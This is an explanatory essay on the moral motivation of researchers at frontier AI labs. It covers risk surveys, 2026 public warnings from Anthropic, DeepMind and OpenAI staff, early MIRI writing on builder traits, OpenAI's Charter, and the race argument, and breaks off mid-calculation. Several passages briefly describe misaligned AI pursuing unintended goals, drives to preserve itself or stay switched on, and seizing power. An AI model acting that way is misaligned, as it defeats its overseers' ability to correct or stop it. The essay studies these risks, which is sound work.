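# Idealism and moral motivation among the researchers who build advanced AI

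## The people who build advanced AI and the risks they say they are taking

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of their researchers say the technology could kill everyone. If they believe this, why do they keep building it?

People inside the field have argued over that question for years. It reached a wider public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said it had become "a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people". One common reply is that such work takes unusual moral conviction. Whether that is right depends partly on how large the builders think the danger is, which is harder to establish than it appears from the headlines.

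### The labs and the work

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their researchers design the models, prepare the training data, run the training on very large numbers of specialised chips, and test the results. These companies hope to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A further stage is superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task.

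People in the field divide the work into capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which aims to make them do what people intend and to limit the harm they cause. Much safety research deals with misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the central concerns of researchers inside the labs is how misalignment could interact with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains the next AI, possibly faster than human researchers could. A small flaw in one generation's goals might then pass to the next before anyone noticed.

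In daily work, capabilities and safety are hard to separate. A researcher who fixes a model that often ignores its instructions makes it safer, and also makes it a product that more customers will pay for. A company can use a test of how well a model breaks into computer systems to detect a danger, but its engineers can also treat the score as a target to raise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict between the two, arguing that more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. When a more powerful model does stray, however, the consequences can be worse. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a temporary work stoppage, assumes that researchers can tell which work is which, since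 it asks them to step away from "AI capability work" if enough of their peers promise the same. Someone who trains ever larger models probably can, but this is much less clear for someone who teaches models to follow instructions. A job title is therefore weak evidence of whether a person adds to the danger or reduces it.

### How large researchers think the risk is

The best-known figures come from surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace ran for the research group AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported the first results of the 2022 survey, which 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences answered. The typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. For a version of the question specifically about humanity losing control of advanced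 AI, the typical answer was 10%. The same researchers expected even odds of human-level machine intelligence only by 2059, so most of them were describing a distant danger.

For the 2023 round, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in any of six top venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The team randomly assigned different versions of the extinction question. The main version, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely it was that AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high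 answers. The 5% covers more than extinction, since "disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These figures make it less strange that people build a technology they consider dangerous. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and end poverty may think the work is worth a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. That reasoning doesn't settle who gave researchers permission to take the risk on everyone's behalf.

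One reason to doubt the 5% median is that people who fear AI may be more likely to fill in surveys about it. Grace has a good answer to this, which is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines produced the same median as everybody else. The framing of the questions is a harder problem. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way the questions put extinction in front of respondents, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. People may also write "5%" when they mean "small, but I can't rule it out". Grace calls the answers rough estimates and does not offer them as reliable forecasts. The answers show that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously, but they don't show much more than that.

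They are also old. The AI Impacts account still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", and in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the 2023 answers as its human yardstick when it put the same question to 241 AI models. Newer surveys of people exist, but they measure different things:

- A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential risk is not the main worry, and Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, gives the share as 3%. The response rate, by Grace's account, was 4%.
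- Epoch AI, a research group, looked at a survey of people who had forecast AI progress in 2025. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. They were mostly junior AI professionals with opinions common in the AI safety community.
- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

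The 3% and 5% figures are compatible, although people often treat them as conflicting. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as their single biggest worry because it is already here. A person's wish to slow down also doesn't show what odds they have in mind.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and received 111 replies. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, believing that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will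 develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff.

In Field's sample, the respondents who knew the arguments about AI risk least well were also the least worried. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field suggests starting by explaining the concepts better. That may be right, but concern could equally lead to familiarity, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also included only 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship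 programme to which Field belonged. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and many of them must also think others exaggerate those risks.

Safety specialists also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* collected 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024. Seven interviewees accepted, at least to some degree, the standard story of an AI that seizes power, and two rejected it. Some said that one of the safety movement's mistakes was supporting the leading AI companies.

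These surveys sampled people who had published academic papers, some of whom work at frontier labs, but none sampled frontier-lab staff as a group. The evidence about the people who build the most capable systems consists mainly of what individuals have chosen to say in public.

### The statements of September 2026

Evan Hubinger made the bluntest of those statements in a reply to Coxon. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, so he is in charge of research on the problem he was describing. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He was talking about future systems, and Common Dreams quotes him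 as saying that "the risk from present models is low". GDN Online noted that he did not explain how the extinction would happen.

Hubinger's estimate is further from the survey results than it looks. News reports compared it with the 10% chance of losing control of AI that researchers gave in 2022. Hubinger's estimate was higher and covered only ten years, whereas the researchers' had no ten-year limit and most of them thought human-level AI was decades away.

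Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, the worry is not confined to outsiders and nervous newcomers, but this is one insider's impression, not a measurement. Senior staff see unreleased models, which could make them more concerned. They may also have joined early, when fear of AI was a more common reason to join a company like Anthropic, and in that case their greater concern would be weak evidence that the risk is high.

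Both men gave personal views. Nolan notes that Marks said he was not speaking for Anthropic, and Hubinger introduced his figure with "I personally think". Others at the labs have said similar things. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward "at all costs seems absurd" once a person has taken in the stakes.

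The largest collective statement is *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed in July 2026. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it, but gave no probability. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing it. People who sign such a letter, or who post about extinction under their own names, are not a random sample of their colleagues, because those with milder views have less reason to speak and some who are more frightened may keep quiet to protect their jobs.

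The numbers are also hard to compare because speakers attach them to different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. It lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. His own words, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), were that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean that everyone dies. Axios observed that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but that almost nobody would board a plane on those odds. This shorthand explains the tone in which researchers discuss such figures.

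### Idealism and two kinds of conviction

A belief about risk does not explain what a person does unless something connects the belief to the behaviour. For example, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes AI researchers in academia who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who seem to live as they did before.

A person is morally motivated when they act because they think the act is right. Idealism is broader. An idealist bases major choices on a picture of a better world, even when other choices would bring more money or comfort. Neither term implies that the person is correct. Idealists can do great damage, and people can do good while working only for the salary.

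Two more terms matter for judging a researcher's decision to work on advanced AI. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If a lab has fifty good applicants for one post, an engineer who turns it down may change very little, because the next applicant would do nearly the same work. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out or share in. A bookkeeper who knowingly keeps the accounts for a fraud is complicit in it even if the firm could easily have replaced her. Two researchers who agree exactly about the risk can therefore still disagree about whether to take the job, if one is concerned with counterfactual impact and the other with complicity.

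"Conviction" is more confusing because people use it to mean two different things. Conviction as commitment is strong moral motivation that holds even when acting on it means losing money, status or comfort. Someone who gave up meat on principle and still declines it when this offends a host has this kind of conviction, though they may doubt that one person's diet changes anything. Conviction as confidence is a strong, well-grounded belief that taking part is better than the alternatives. A patient who chooses an operation over medication after reading the trial results and hearing two specialists agree has this kind, and doesn't need to be brave to have it.

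A researcher can have moral motivation without confidence in their lab's strategy, or the reverse. Hubinger's post expresses deep concern and a belief that his employer is trying, but it doesn't express confidence in the outcome, since he admits that there is no plan. An engineer might be certain that a careful lab ought to lead the field and still leave that lab as soon as a competitor doubled her pay.

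## Why the builders are said to need unusual conviction

The idea that the builders of advanced AI need special moral qualities is older than any of the frontier labs. It comes from a small group of writers and programmers who, around 2000, wanted to create a superintelligence and had very little money. In their first statement of what a builder must be like, they asked for less than people now tend to assume.

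### Sharing humanity's fate

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) described the people he hoped would bring about the Singularity, meaning the technological creation of intelligence greater than human. Yudkowsky was then about twenty, a self-taught AI theorist and a founder of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Four of his principles were part of his definition of a "Singularitarian". One of these, Globalism, required a builder to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. A builder who hoped to become a god had to believe that everyone else would get the same chance. One who expected the new intelligence to exterminate people had to accept that it would kill her too. One who thought the first team to succeed would control the universe had to be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian get there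 first.

Yudkowsky said outright that his principle, Globalism, did not demand altruism. He compared it to libertarianism, which includes people who want liberty for everyone for purely selfish reasons but not people who want it only for themselves. Globalism likewise excluded anyone who wanted a private Singularity.

Altruism matters when self-interest permits builders to take more risk than other people would accept. Even a selfish builder has a reason to be careful if builders share everyone's fate, but a gamble can still be good for the builder and bad for most other people. An elderly engineer who expects AI to cure ageing might accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for a good chance of another century of life. Billions of younger people would face the same risk, without being asked, for a smaller gain.

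Yudkowsky's motives were altruistic. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he was working to end death, cruelty and poverty permanently. But his conviction led him to favor speed. He thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible, and he objected that delay would condemn people now living to die of old age. Under another of his principles, Independence, the last Singularitarian left alive would carry on the work alone, so the principle would not help anyone to stop.

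By 2003 Yudkowsky was more selective. *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer* was his hiring page for people who might write a "seed AI", a program that would go on to improve itself. Jeff Kaufman quotes parts of it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017). Yudkowsky warned that there might be few places for "nongeniuses" and said he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". He said he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away". He also said that much of it was obvious to anyone with "a sharp sense of Singularity ethics", and that the people he would eventually hire needed only a hint.

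This is a questionable way to find good people. A frightening job notice deters readers who doubt themselves, including some conscientious ones, but does little to deter someone convinced of their own genius and excellent ethics. The notice also somewhat damaged the institute's credibility. A machine-learning researcher told Kaufman that a crank had clearly written the page, and Kaufman himself at first took it for a parody. When Kaufman asked Yudkowsky about it years later, Yudkowsky responded more like a scientist who would no longer write an old paper than like one retracting it.

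### Six traits and the reasons for them

The fullest early specification came from the institute's director. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, described the people the institute would need if it ever tried to build "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI with goals that are good for humanity. He called them "superhero mathematicians" and gave a reason for each trait:

- **Mathematical talent**, at about the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because the team would have to create a lot of new mathematics.
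- **Trustworthiness**, because most of the work would concern the design of AI systems in general, and a leak to people who cared less about safety could make that work more dangerous.
- **Altruism**, of a robust kind, because the fate of humanity might be in the team's hands.
- **Determination**, because the problem was very hard.
- **Deep commitment to reducing AI risk**, because a hedge fund or Google might otherwise hire members away "with all their potentially dangerous knowledge".
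- **Unusual rationality**, to avoid philosophical confusion and to help the group work well together.

Trustworthiness and commitment serve much the same purpose here, to keep dangerous knowledge inside the team. They are closer to what an intelligence service wants from its officers than to moral goodness in general. Colleagues could trust someone who would lie to keep AI risk low, even though the public couldn't. One commenter suggested that Muehlhauser would surely prefer such a person to someone who would tell the truth whatever the consequences.

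Altruism is the only trait on the list that directly concerns how members would treat everybody else. But Yudkowsky thought the builders should have the AI work out what the human species as a whole would want after reflection, rather than build in their own idea of the good. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he complained that readers kept missing this. Under this plan, a builder needs restraint rather than especially admirable values, because she must leave her own values out when she has the power to put them in. She also needs the skill to do something nobody knew how to do.

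Muehlhauser thought that the number of people on Earth who met all the criteria might be "very close to 0", so he proposed that the institute train some. It would start with people who had mathematical ability, since that seemed the hardest trait to change, teach them about AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. It would then pick the most altruistic, trustworthy and hard-working of these and try them out for three months. The plan has an obvious weakness, because the candidates would learn about the cause from the same people who later judged their commitment to it, and would know very well what those people hoped to hear.

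### Should a rational person be so sure?

A commenter, apparently Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, thought that some of the traits conflicted. He argued that a highly rational person would be very uncertain about morality, so others might not describe them as altruistic. He counted Yudkowsky's apparent certainty about utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, as evidence against Yudkowsky's rationality. He thought that if the institute had to choose, it should take the more rational candidate over the more altruistic one. He saw a similar conflict between rationality and commitment, because a rational person might think that reducing AI risk was probably the best thing to do but would be ready to drop it if better evidence or arguments came along.

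The reply was that moral uncertainty need not make people selfish in practice, because they can often do a great deal for others while giving up little themselves. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance each to the impartial view, that everyone's welfare counts equally, and the selfish view, that only her own counts. An act would lower her welfare by one unit and raise strangers' welfare by a hundred. This is a loss of 1 on the selfish view and a gain of 99 on the impartial view, for an average gain of 49. She should do it even if she gives the impartial view only a 2% chance. So a person with serious doubts about morality could behave much more altruistically than most people do.

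This is a good reply, but the calculation assumes that a unit of value on one theory is worth the same as a unit on the other. The person who made the reply also admitted to not knowing how to deal with moral uncertainty. Dai pointed out, too, that he might share more values with a less altruistic candidate than with a more altruistic one. By the end of the exchange, the defender of altruism had conceded that altruism was not certain to be desirable in a team member, even with all else equal.

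Nobody in that exchange really answered the point about commitment, which matters more to whether builders need conviction. Two commenters objected only to conviction in the sense of confidence. Dai wanted people who strongly suspected that every idea contains flaws, since he thought this a better motive for finding them than "having something to protect". Another commenter, much ruder, complained that Muehlhauser wanted people committed to reducing AI risk when he should have wanted people committed to finding out the truth, even if it turned out that the institute was mistaken.

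Another problem is that anyone can claim to be altruistic. Dai acknowledged in passing that Yudkowsky's utilitarianism might be "just a front for PR purposes". Once an employer says it wants altruists, a candidate who cares mainly about the job has every reason to sound like one. Muehlhauser's three-month trial would have helped a little, because laziness and indiscretion tend to show, but it could not have tested how someone would behave with control over a superintelligence. One commenter warned that people may follow rules that make them generous only in some circumstances, so good conduct in a junior post is poor evidence of how they would act with enormous power.

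### The argument, premise by premise

Neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser wrote out a complete argument for requiring idealists. Put together from what they did write, and from what the labs later promised, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could kill everyone or settle humanity's future for good.
2. Nobody outside the team can reliably stop it from making a terrible mistake.
3. Money, fame and power will tempt the team to take risks it shouldn't take.
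4. The team must therefore be able to stop, or to let someone else go first, when this costs its members a great deal.

The conclusion is that the builders need conviction as commitment, and more of it than most jobs require.

The first premise doesn't require a high estimate of the danger. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is enough, and so is a much lower figure. But high stakes alone don't create a need for idealists. Airline passengers rightly trust their lives to pilots whose motives they don't know, because of licences, checklists, a second pilot and crash investigators. Even a pilot who cares only about her salary will usually land the plane safely. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise, that AI has no equivalent of these safeguards.

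In the early years this was partly the founders' own choice. In his *Principles*, Yudkowsky opposed suppressing dangerous technologies because, he argued, a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he came to favour a seed AI designed by a private research team. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate AI, and Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that he based his case on the likelihood of unsafe AI without regulation and didn't claim to know exactly how to regulate it. His *SIAI critique* links to a draft regulation he wrote at the institute's request and accuses the institute of "contempt for the democratic process".

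Yudkowsky's challenge was fair, since a call to regulate something is not yet a plan. But the lack of a good rule in 2003 was a weak reason to rely on the character of a few people. Muehlhauser's plan made the problem worse, because a team that works in secret has no outside checks and so needs exceptional members. One commenter observed that if the institute's safety depended on perfect secrecy and commitment from even half a dozen researchers, by its own standards it should not be trying to build advanced AI.

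An engineer at a frontier lab today did not choose her legal environment in the same way, and some of the industry's leaders want stronger checks. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" in July 2026. That is some evidence for the second premise, because he would be unlikely to ask for compulsory tests if he thought the existing checks were enough. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't involve anybody's character, since less would depend on the conscience of the people doing the work if governments could test and forbid more.

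There is surprisingly little disagreement that the power of advanced AI could tempt the people who build it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things" (Euronews, 2026). Tolkien's ring corrupts those who carry it, including some who want to use it for good. Altman concluded that the technology should be shared widely so that no one has the ring, not that a better person should hold it. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2000, writing that human beings, with their evolved emotions, should not trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards. If they are right, the third premise is true, but it also makes the conclusion harder to defend, because idealists are human too. Altruism may well help a person resist a large salary, but it gives her less protection against the thought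 that great power would be safest with her. Whether moral conviction weakens or strengthens that thought is partly a question for psychologists.

The last premise best explains why people ask for commitment in particular. Stopping means giving up income, colleagues and perhaps a place in history, and a person who is only mildly motivated probably won't do it. But the commitment has to be to the outcome rather than the project. Yudkowsky's last Singularitarian, who keeps working alone, has plenty of conviction but would be dangerous to employ if the project turned out to be a mistake. Dai's objection also applies here, because someone who is certain that her lab will save the world will be slow to notice evidence that it won't. The argument therefore supports a rather uncomfortable combination of firm commitment to avoiding disaster and only moderate confidence in one's own employer. It supports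 having people like this in addition to outside checks, in case those checks fail, but not as a replacement for them.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI turned the fourth premise into a public promise in its 2018 Charter. The company defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said it worried that the last stage of development might become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

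OpenAI's promise closely resembles Yudkowsky's Globalism, whether or not OpenAI had it in mind. Yudkowsky had excluded anyone who would count another person's success as a failure, and OpenAI promised not to be that sort of company. But the promise is narrower than it may look. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to succeeding, when OpenAI had the most to lose by deciding that the rival qualified. The promise also doesn't cover cases where the work is too dangerous and no careful rival is ahead. And in the same Charter, OpenAI said that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, which gives its staff a standing reason to keep going.

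*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI but did not repeat the Charter's promise to step aside. Altman wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the promise in one way, because the reason to wait is an unsolved safety problem rather than a rival's lead. It is also weaker, because it sets no trigger and states an expectation rather than a commitment. Euronews reported the change as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside, but the company still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so it seems not to have formally withdrawn the promise. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured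 into a for-profit business. Someone who joined in 2018 because of the Charter would now have to decide whether the newer wording is good enough.

### Missionaries, mercenaries and hiring for belief

Altman also treated conviction as a competitive advantage in the summer of 2025, after Meta had hired several of OpenAI's researchers for its new superintelligence group. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* quotes his message to staff, in which he wrote that he was proud of how "mission-oriented" the industry was, although there would always be some mercenaries, and that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries." He said that OpenAI cared about building AGI "in a good way" and that other companies treated it as a means to some other mission.

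In the same message, Altman told them that OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive*, reported that he also said there was "much more upside" in OpenAI's stock than in Meta's. Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful'*, found this inconsistent with his contempt for Meta's money. That seems a little harsh, since we don't usually doubt a surgeon's motives because her hospital pays her well. But the message makes it difficult to infer a researcher's motives from a decision to stay, because Altman offered both a cause and a financial reason, and someone who cared only about money would have stayed too.

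"Missionary" is also ambiguous. In Altman's contrast, the missionary turns down a rival's offer and stays at OpenAI, much like Muehlhauser's committed team member, whom Google cannot hire away. But if idealists are needed because somebody must be willing to stop, the right person is someone who would leave OpenAI if its work became too dangerous. A company can sincerely want loyal believers without much wanting to employ people who would leave for that reason.

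Labs can try to find believers when they hire. Anthropic's application forms have asked candidates why they want to work there and told them that the company values the answer highly. This question probably helps exclude people who have never thought about the subject. It is worse at separating committed candidates from those who are merely well prepared, and this gets harder as the job becomes more attractive. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 20 are truly committed, and interviewers pass 90% of those and 40% of the others. Then 18 committed and 32 uncommitted people pass, so nearly two-thirds of those who pass are uncommitted. If higher pay attracts another 100 uncommitted applicants, that share rises to 80%, even if the interviewers are just as skilled as before.

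### From attracting people to restraining them

In the 2000s, projects working on advanced AI had to rely on conviction to attract people, because they offered little money or prestige. When Peter Voss advertised for staff at his small general AI company in December 2002, he warned that he would pay mainly in "equity and satisfaction", with only a small amount of cash (Voss 2002, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*). At the end of the decade, the Singularity Institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* still offered only room, board and airfare. Few outsiders would have been impressed to hear that someone had taken either position.

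People in those years also had self-interested motives. Voss's recruits would have owned part of the company, and Yudkowsky had allowed people to take part in the hope of godhood. He also wrote that trying to save the world had freed him from the ordinary guilt of a comfortable life, and called this "a nice feeling". But the rewards were speculative or private, and a person who wanted money or a good reputation had easier ways to get them.

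When Muehlhauser wrote his list in 2012, he was still trying to persuade gifted mathematicians to care about AI risk, but he already worried that richer employers would hire them away. Labs can now offer large sums and the attention of governments, so they don't need to rely on conviction to recruit. People who invoke conviction today usually want it to restrain builders, by making an engineer refuse a project, report a danger or give up a job that thousands of others would like. Jacob Coxon's demand that participants have extraordinary confidence in what they are doing is also a restraint, though it concerns confidence more than commitment. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* went further and asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down, which suggests they didn't expect their own consciences to be enough.

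The change also means that outsiders can learn less about someone's motives from their choice of work. A visiting fellow who moved across the country for a bed and meals showed that the cause mattered more to her than a salary. An engineer who joins a frontier lab today may care just as much, but taking the job is no longer evidence of it.

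## The case for working at a frontier lab

The most candid people who have explained why they took these jobs concede much of what their critics say. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. He left in late 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character and values its AI model, Claude, should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic could well play an important part in that, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

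Daniel Eth (2023), in *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don’t AI Researchers Quit?*, listed seven reasons why worried researchers carry on. He wrote for lay readers, some of whom had found the behaviour so puzzling that they suspected a conspiracy. His reasons have aged unevenly:

- *Their own research isn't risky.* Many academics can still say this. It is harder for lab staff, because the "overwhelming majority" of roles at frontier companies seem likely to speed up progress towards very powerful AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice.
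- *AGI is inevitable and will go better if they take part.* This is still the main reason in 2026.
- *AGI is far enough away to keep working for now.* Few people at a frontier lab could say this today. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years off.
- *Science is worth doing for its own sake.* Lab leaders rarely say this in public, although it may still motivate plenty of their staff. Carlsmith mentions wanting "to be part of the action" as an example of a bad justification.
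- *The benefits outweigh even a risk of extinction.* People still say this, usually together with the claim that AGI is inevitable.
- *AI reduces other catastrophic risks by more than it adds.* A narrower version survives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously.
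- *AGI is worth it even if humanity dies out.* Amodei and Carlsmith both treat extinction as the disaster to avoid. A company essay is not where anyone would expect to find this view, whoever holds it.

Someone who thinks the danger is tiny needs little justification for working at a frontier lab. Yann LeCun, whom 80,000 Hours described as a vocal sceptic of AI safety, was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and the industry staff in Field's survey tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. To them, building AI is useful work with ordinary drawbacks. People who accept a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe and join anyway have more to justify. They mostly appeal to the benefits of AI, the race to build it, the needs of safety research and the influence of careful people on the inside.

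### The benefits and the cost of delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the fastest way to find new treatments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined millions of copies of a very capable AI working together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They couldn't cure everything overnight, because cells take time to grow and clinical trials take years. But he estimated that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, many of them new tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

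Amodei thinks scientists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. He points out that the same few people often make them, and that many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. This evidence is suggestive, though the same few people may succeed repeatedly partly because they run the best-funded laboratories. Even if Amodei is several times too optimistic, the benefit would be enormous.

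The work would also be urgent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later. If AI brings cures sooner, more people will die with each year that it is delayed.

Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of them, a year's delay would mean about 27 million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about 8 billion deaths, so the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than about a third of a percentage point. Nobody knows whether a year of extra safety work would do that, but the reduction needed is small, and Amodei himself now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

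Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if developers delayed superintelligence by at least a few years to learn how to make it safe. In his view, the benefits to medicine and economic growth do not currently justify the risk any company would take by building it.

The benefits are also little help in deciding who should build AI. Amodei wrote in 2024 that many of them seemed inevitable because market forces were driving the technology, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He gave this as a reason for talking mostly about risk. But if those benefits are coming anyway, one more engineer can't take much credit for them.

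### The race argument

According to the race argument, others will build advanced AI anyway, so careful people should build it first. Carlsmith thinks only an argument of this kind could justify trying to develop superintelligence now. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by a Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to developers who care less about safety. The idea is also familiar at Google DeepMind, where Allan Dafoe works on AI governance. 80,000 Hours lists its interview with him as "why technology is unstoppable & how to shape AI development anyway".

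Holden Karnofsky has defended working at a frontier lab most bluntly. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) summarises his view that the AI race is not a coordination problem, in which everybody would gladly stop if the others did. Karnofsky thinks some competitors simply want to win. In the interview, recorded in July 2025, he imagined how they would react if Anthropic dropped out, "This is awesome! Now we have a better chance of winning". They would also find it easier to hire people who want to be at the frontier.

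If he is right, quitting the race achieves little. It doesn't follow that joining was a good idea, because a new competitor can make everybody hurry. Invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a rival lab leads the field and 10% if a careful lab leads. The careful lab doesn't exist yet. If its founders start it, it has a 30% chance of leading, but the extra competition adds 3 percentage points of risk whoever wins. The risk after it enters is:

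0.3 × 13% + 0.7 × 23% = 3.9% + 16.1% = 20%

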